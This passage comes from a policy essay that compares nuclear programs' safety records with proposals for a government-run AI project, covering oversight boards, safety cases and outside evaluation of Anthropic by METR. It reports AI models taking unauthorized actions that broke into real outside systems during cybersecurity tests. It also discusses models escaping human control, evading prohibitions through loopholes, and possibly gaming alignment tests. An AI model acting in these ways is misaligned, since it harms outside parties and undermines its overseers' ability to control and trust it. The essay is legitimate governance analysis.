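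Legal immunity probably made it easier to neglect Hanford's neighbors. But TEPCO had unlimited liability for nuclear damage under Japanese law and still did not build defenses. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a private owner is partly immune from the consequences of a large enough accident, regardless of its legal liability. The Japanese government took control of TEPCO in 2012 to keep it running.

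Rickover's admirers tend to attribute his program's safety record to technical knowledge and long tenure. The current director of Naval Reactors calls himself "a lifelong operator of nuclear reactors" in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026). The Soviet program also had experienced technical leaders. Efim Slavsky, an engineer who had helped to run Mayak in its first years, headed the Soviet atomic ministry for most of the period from 1957 to 1986. The physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, scientific leader of both the submarine reactors and the RBMK, ran the country's main nuclear institute for almost as long. Expertise and long service may be necessary for a good safety record, but they are clearly not sufficient.

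Criticality accidents became much rarer after the 1960s, and better understanding of the technology helped greatly. But the workers who poured uranium solution from buckets at Tokaimura had not learned of the danger, which physicists had understood for half a century.

State control still matters in this account because it frees a program from some of the limits on a private firm, including the need to make a profit, the threat of lawsuits and the duty to disclose. Rickover used that freedom to spend heavily on safety, while Mayak's managers used it to dump waste in a river. If this is right, state control makes both very good and very bad safety records more likely, and the result depends more on who is in charge and who can correct them. The cases fit this idea but are too few to establish it.

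### Few cases and famous ones

There are about as many possible explanations as programs, so no statistical method could separate their effects. Several also tend to occur together, since the plants in the greatest hurry were usually the most secret, the least open to lawsuits and the earliest to use a new technology.

The cases also come from different eras. Hanford's first operators worked before anyone had run a large reactor, while TEPCO had decades of experience and modern computers. Comparing them makes private operation look better than it would have in 1944.

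Contractors make state and private records hard to separate. General Electric operated Hanford, which has one of the dirtiest records, for almost two decades. It also ran a laboratory for Naval Reactors, which has one of the best records, and designed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, the site of one of the worst accidents.

The most serious source of bias is probably that cases are chosen because they are famous. People study Naval Reactors because it succeeded, and Mayak, Three Mile Island and Fukushima because they failed. France's EDF, which has been mostly or wholly state-owned since 1946 and runs more than 50 power reactors, rarely comes up in these arguments. Fuel has melted in older EDF reactors, but the company has had no accident on the scale of the famous ones. China's submarines had only about 100 reactor-years of operation by Ølgaard's count, and none of the 61 reported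 events he examined was Chinese. That could be because the reactors were safe, because they had run so little, or because nobody outside China heard about any accidents.

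## What the record implies for a state-run AI project

American proposals for government control of AI range from buying shares in companies to building a second Manhattan Project. Few would have the government own, fund and direct the work, as it did at Hanford. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest. He expects the leading companies to end up working for a government project much as defense contractors do. In 2024 the US-China commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, mainly through long contracts and funding for private firms. The journalist Spencer Ackerman has called for nationalization. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, which would not necessarily put it in charge of the work.

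Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recounts, and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a Department of Energy post that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". The department's actual program, the Genesis Mission, is more modest than those comparisons suggest. It uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to develop AI for science, and it leaves the leading AI companies in private hands. If Congress did create a state AGI project, the department would be a natural choice to run it, although it is currently refusing to give documents to its own safety board.

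In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that officials would replace competition with political choices about which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He lists dangers to competition, innovation, national competitiveness, speech and freedom, but doesn't include accidents. He would prefer broad taxes or generally applicable regulations.

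Gibbons says earlier writers neglected three parts of the nuclear analogy: safety, command, and the Manhattan Project framing. She finds the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility, whether a President with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company deciding to release a model. But she thinks it misleads in other ways. She also wants to give the government more time to deal with the threats from AI.

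The Naval Reactors program is a more relevant example for a state-run AI project than the Manhattan Project, because an AI project would have to keep operating what it built. The Manhattan Project had to deliver a few bombs quickly and could leave the waste to others. That makes it a poor guide to safety, though supporters of a state AI project mostly use it as their model.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

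Physicists understood the basics of fission before anyone built a bomb. Hanford's planners could calculate how much plutonium a reactor would make and how soon its cooling water would boil if the pumps failed. Engineers can calculate whether a given mass and shape of plutonium will go critical, so a plant can prevent many accidents by using narrow pipes. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI model. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but they can't reliably work out from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation.

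Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the tests. Nuclear engineers also made large mistakes, but measurements at working reactors revealed one of them, an error about the RBMK's void coefficient.

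Nuclear material is also much harder to steal than software. Losing track of six warheads at Minot did not create more of them, and they were eventually found, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. The essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* notes that at least three Soviet spies succeeded at Los Alamos and that the Soviet Union had a bomb four years later. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to build Mayak to make the plutonium, whereas someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

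Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible to protect models from determined states without government help. That is a good argument for government involvement, but a government could help guard a company's computers without owning the company. Software has one safety advantage over bombs, because a developer can install a fix on every copy it controls at once. Sandia's engineers spent years trying to get old bombs modified.

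Past performance is less informative for an AI project because the technology changes quickly. The Navy can add up 7,600 reactor-years because its reactors resemble one another and their designs change slowly. AI developers replace their models within months. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came out on November 5 and assessed the models that the AI company Anthropic had on July 15, nearly four months earlier.

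Developers can make up for some of this by running a test thousands of times, which nobody can do with a reactor meltdown. But the results depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents in which the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests and models differed, so neither figure shows how often the next model would do such things in ordinary use.

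Finally, a few thousand selected and trained people operate naval reactors, while AI companies have many millions of users whom nobody selects. Gibbons points out that much of the harm from AI would come from what these users do with it. A state project could restrict access, but it would give up much of the technology's economic value and still face risks from its own staff and machines. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a thief could steal a model used only inside the project, and that a capable enough model could escape human control before its training was finished.

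Because of these differences, the Navy's record cannot be used to estimate how often a state AI project would have accidents. Findings about organizations apply more readily, because AI engineers can also hide mistakes, their managers can ignore warnings, and a government can classify an embarrassing report.

### Engineering without a specification

Some of the Navy's technical methods may not work for AI, because they depend on knowing what a machine is supposed to do. Byrnes (2026) discusses this problem in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam had argued that people worried about AI catastrophe were badly wrong to reject safety practices from other fields, and that someone should write a detailed specification. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where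 colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles.

As Byrnes describes the usual method, engineers first specify exactly what a device must do and the conditions it must survive, such as heat, vibration and deliberate attack. They build models that predict how the whole device will perform from the properties of its parts, including their failure rates. They then test the device and compare detailed measurements with the predictions, since a mismatch may reveal something they overlooked. They also inspect the device as they build it, try it at full scale and analyze near misses.

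Byrnes then imagines asking an AGI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running its cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things its owners had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in advance.

Byrnes still thinks engineers need something like these methods, because once AI systems can gain power that people cannot take back, they have to behave well the first time. The specification might describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, but he does not know how anyone would write or test it. He also doubts that any AI company has the ability, culture or time to do this work.

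One objection is that engineers need to specify only what an AI must not do. A reader of the essay recommended Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from unacceptable outcomes and work back to the conditions that could produce them. Sandia's strong links offer some support for this, since they were designed to prevent one outcome, an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sandia could burn and crush the parts to learn how they failed, and a bomb does not look for ways around its switches. Byrnes argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the intent behind them.

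Another argument is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes replies that no safe test resembles a world with millions of very capable AIs acting on their own. He compares this approach to testing a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere by starting with a tenth of the yield. The BORAX-I reactor was a small example of the same problem, since it had run safely many times before the test that destroyed it.

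Another reader suggested building a reliable system out of many unreliable AIs that check one another. This works much better if the AIs make independent errors. Suppose three AIs review each action and each misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all three miss only one in a billion, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss the same one in 1,000. The Strategic Air Command had a similar problem in 1961, when one telephone switch cut two supposedly separate connections.

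Byrnes is persuasive about AI that would run whole companies, but his argument applies less to how an organization handles mistakes. Naval Reactors' staff did not need a theory of the whole reactor to investigate a student who pulled the wrong fuse. Similarly, AI developers can recognize and investigate a break-in at an outside company without fully specifying how their model should behave.

### A government project and the nuclear record

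Hastings-Woodhouse based her seven safety features on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The nuclear record gives reasons to adopt some of them but has no real counterpart to others.

| Safety feature | Closest nuclear case | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports, emergency channels and a process for dissent | Naval Reactors' reports and dissents to the director | Good |
| Power to pause, and proof of safety before each stage | Sandia's power over new bombs but not old ones | Good |
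| A board that can block major decisions | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise | Good, if the board is independent |
| Internal audit and a separate team to estimate risk | SUBSAFE's separate compliance checks | Fair |
| A division to track rivals and prepare for diplomacy | The CIA's silence about Kyshtym | Mixed |
| Technology to verify international agreements | None | None |
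| Limits on research done by AI | None | None |

Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. She would also require a safety case, a documented argument that the next stage is safe, before the project could proceed. Sandia's experience supports this. Robert Peurifoy could refuse to release new bombs without modern safety devices, but he could only recommend changes to the old ones, some of which stayed on alert until 1990. But a pause would be hard to call in a program whose stated purpose was to win a race, like the one the US-China commission proposed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they can't do it safely.

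Her inspectors would have more power than those at the weapons plants. Congress would give a board of technical experts authority to block the training of new models. But she also puts the board in the project's leadership, along with executive branch officials, so its members could end up approving their own plans, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. A separate board would be safer. Congress could also require a quorum for any major training run to start, so that empty seats would stop the project instead of weakening its oversight. A President would then have a reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with allies.

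In the nuclear programs, secrecy was easier to justify for bomb designs than for hazards. For AI, the equivalent of a bomb design would be the model and its training methods. Incident reports and risk estimates are closer to reports of a contaminated river. Deciding what to keep secret is harder than it was at Hanford, because a detailed account of how a model broke out of a test could help someone else build or misuse a model.

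*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but did not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether officials are testing for the right dangers. An opinion article in Common Dreams says that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among the atomic scientists. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger legal protection for whistleblowers as a remedy.

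Her reporting rules would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever the model showed a listed dangerous ability. The reporting threshold would be well below the threshold for stopping, leaving a margin similar to the one in criticality limits.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Fast channels also spread false reports quickly, as happened when a NORAD chip failed in 1980, so recipients need a separate way to check them.

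She also wants dissent to lead to a decision, with a representative who can argue an engineer's case without naming the engineer. This combines the Navy's method of settling disputes with protection for people who fear retaliation. NASA's experience before the Columbia accident suggests that anonymous reporting alone is not enough.

The reporting rules focus on dangerous abilities in the models, but many nuclear accidents started with ordinary human errors, such as a misread batch number at Mayak. A state AI project should also collect reports of bad settings, skipped checks and failed monitors, even when no harm results.

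None of the seven features, as she summarizes them, covers who would pay for harm that appears later. A stolen or released model could cause damage for years after the project ended. The nuclear programs left such costs to later taxpayers and often fought the claims of people who had become ill. Congress could require an AI project to set money aside each year and have an outside body estimate its future costs. It could also let injured people sue, or pay them without requiring proof of negligence.

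### Outside inspection at Anthropic

Private AI companies can already let outsiders inspect them. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR reviews parts of those reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found its evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

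In its next report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were less impressed by the safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

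METR's review was critical, but Anthropic controlled the terms. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The terms improved in October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its systems similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some redactions. METR's first results, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,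 to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish its main conclusions. In a companion review released the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

By the autumn of 2026, METR's access to a private company was in some ways better than the nuclear safety board's access to a government department. But the board has a legal right to information, though the department is resisting it, while METR's access rests only on an agreement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could end that agreement. He also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, that some have close social ties to AI company staff, and that it accepts free use of the companies' models, though not their money.

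Under the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. By a stricter standard, METR is not fully independent, because Anthropic chose it. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it does not just tell Anthropic what Anthropic wants to hear. But METR has so far agreed that the risks were low, so nobody has seen what would happen if it concluded they were high.

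Anthropic also decides for itself when to stop. Its latest safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or halt on its own if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Critics cite this change in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's head, defends it as necessary for flexibility. According to Cotra, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety, so companies sometimes hold back voluntarily, but neither METR nor any other outside evaluator can make them do so.

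Anthropic handled near misses better, though its record also shows why inspection matters. After it disclosed the three break-ins in July, its staff found a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious, and notified everyone affected. A configuration error in tests built by the same outside partner caused all four. Anthropic at first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of that error rather than as evidence about the model's goals, but later retreated from that position. It had also failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological risks.

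Public agencies can make similar mistakes. The UK institute deliberately left internet access on during its tests of Mythos 5, as was its standard practice. It published a report on the incident and has since changed the practice. This was much more open than the Soviet response to Chernobyl, so a state body can disclose a failure promptly if it has less to hide or is more willing to admit mistakes.

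When harm appears later, victims can usually sue a private company more easily than a government, because they don't first have to overcome legal immunity. But a company would run out of money after a large enough catastrophe, as TEPCO would have without state support.

Voluntary inspection also covers only the companies that agree to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A law could require every large developer to admit inspectors, and could let a regulator stop dangerous work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can at private reactors. This would be closer to the general regulation that Thierer prefers than to nationalization. The regulator would still need technical standards to enforce, and Cotra argues that outsiders cannot develop them while companies keep evidence about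 risk to themselves.
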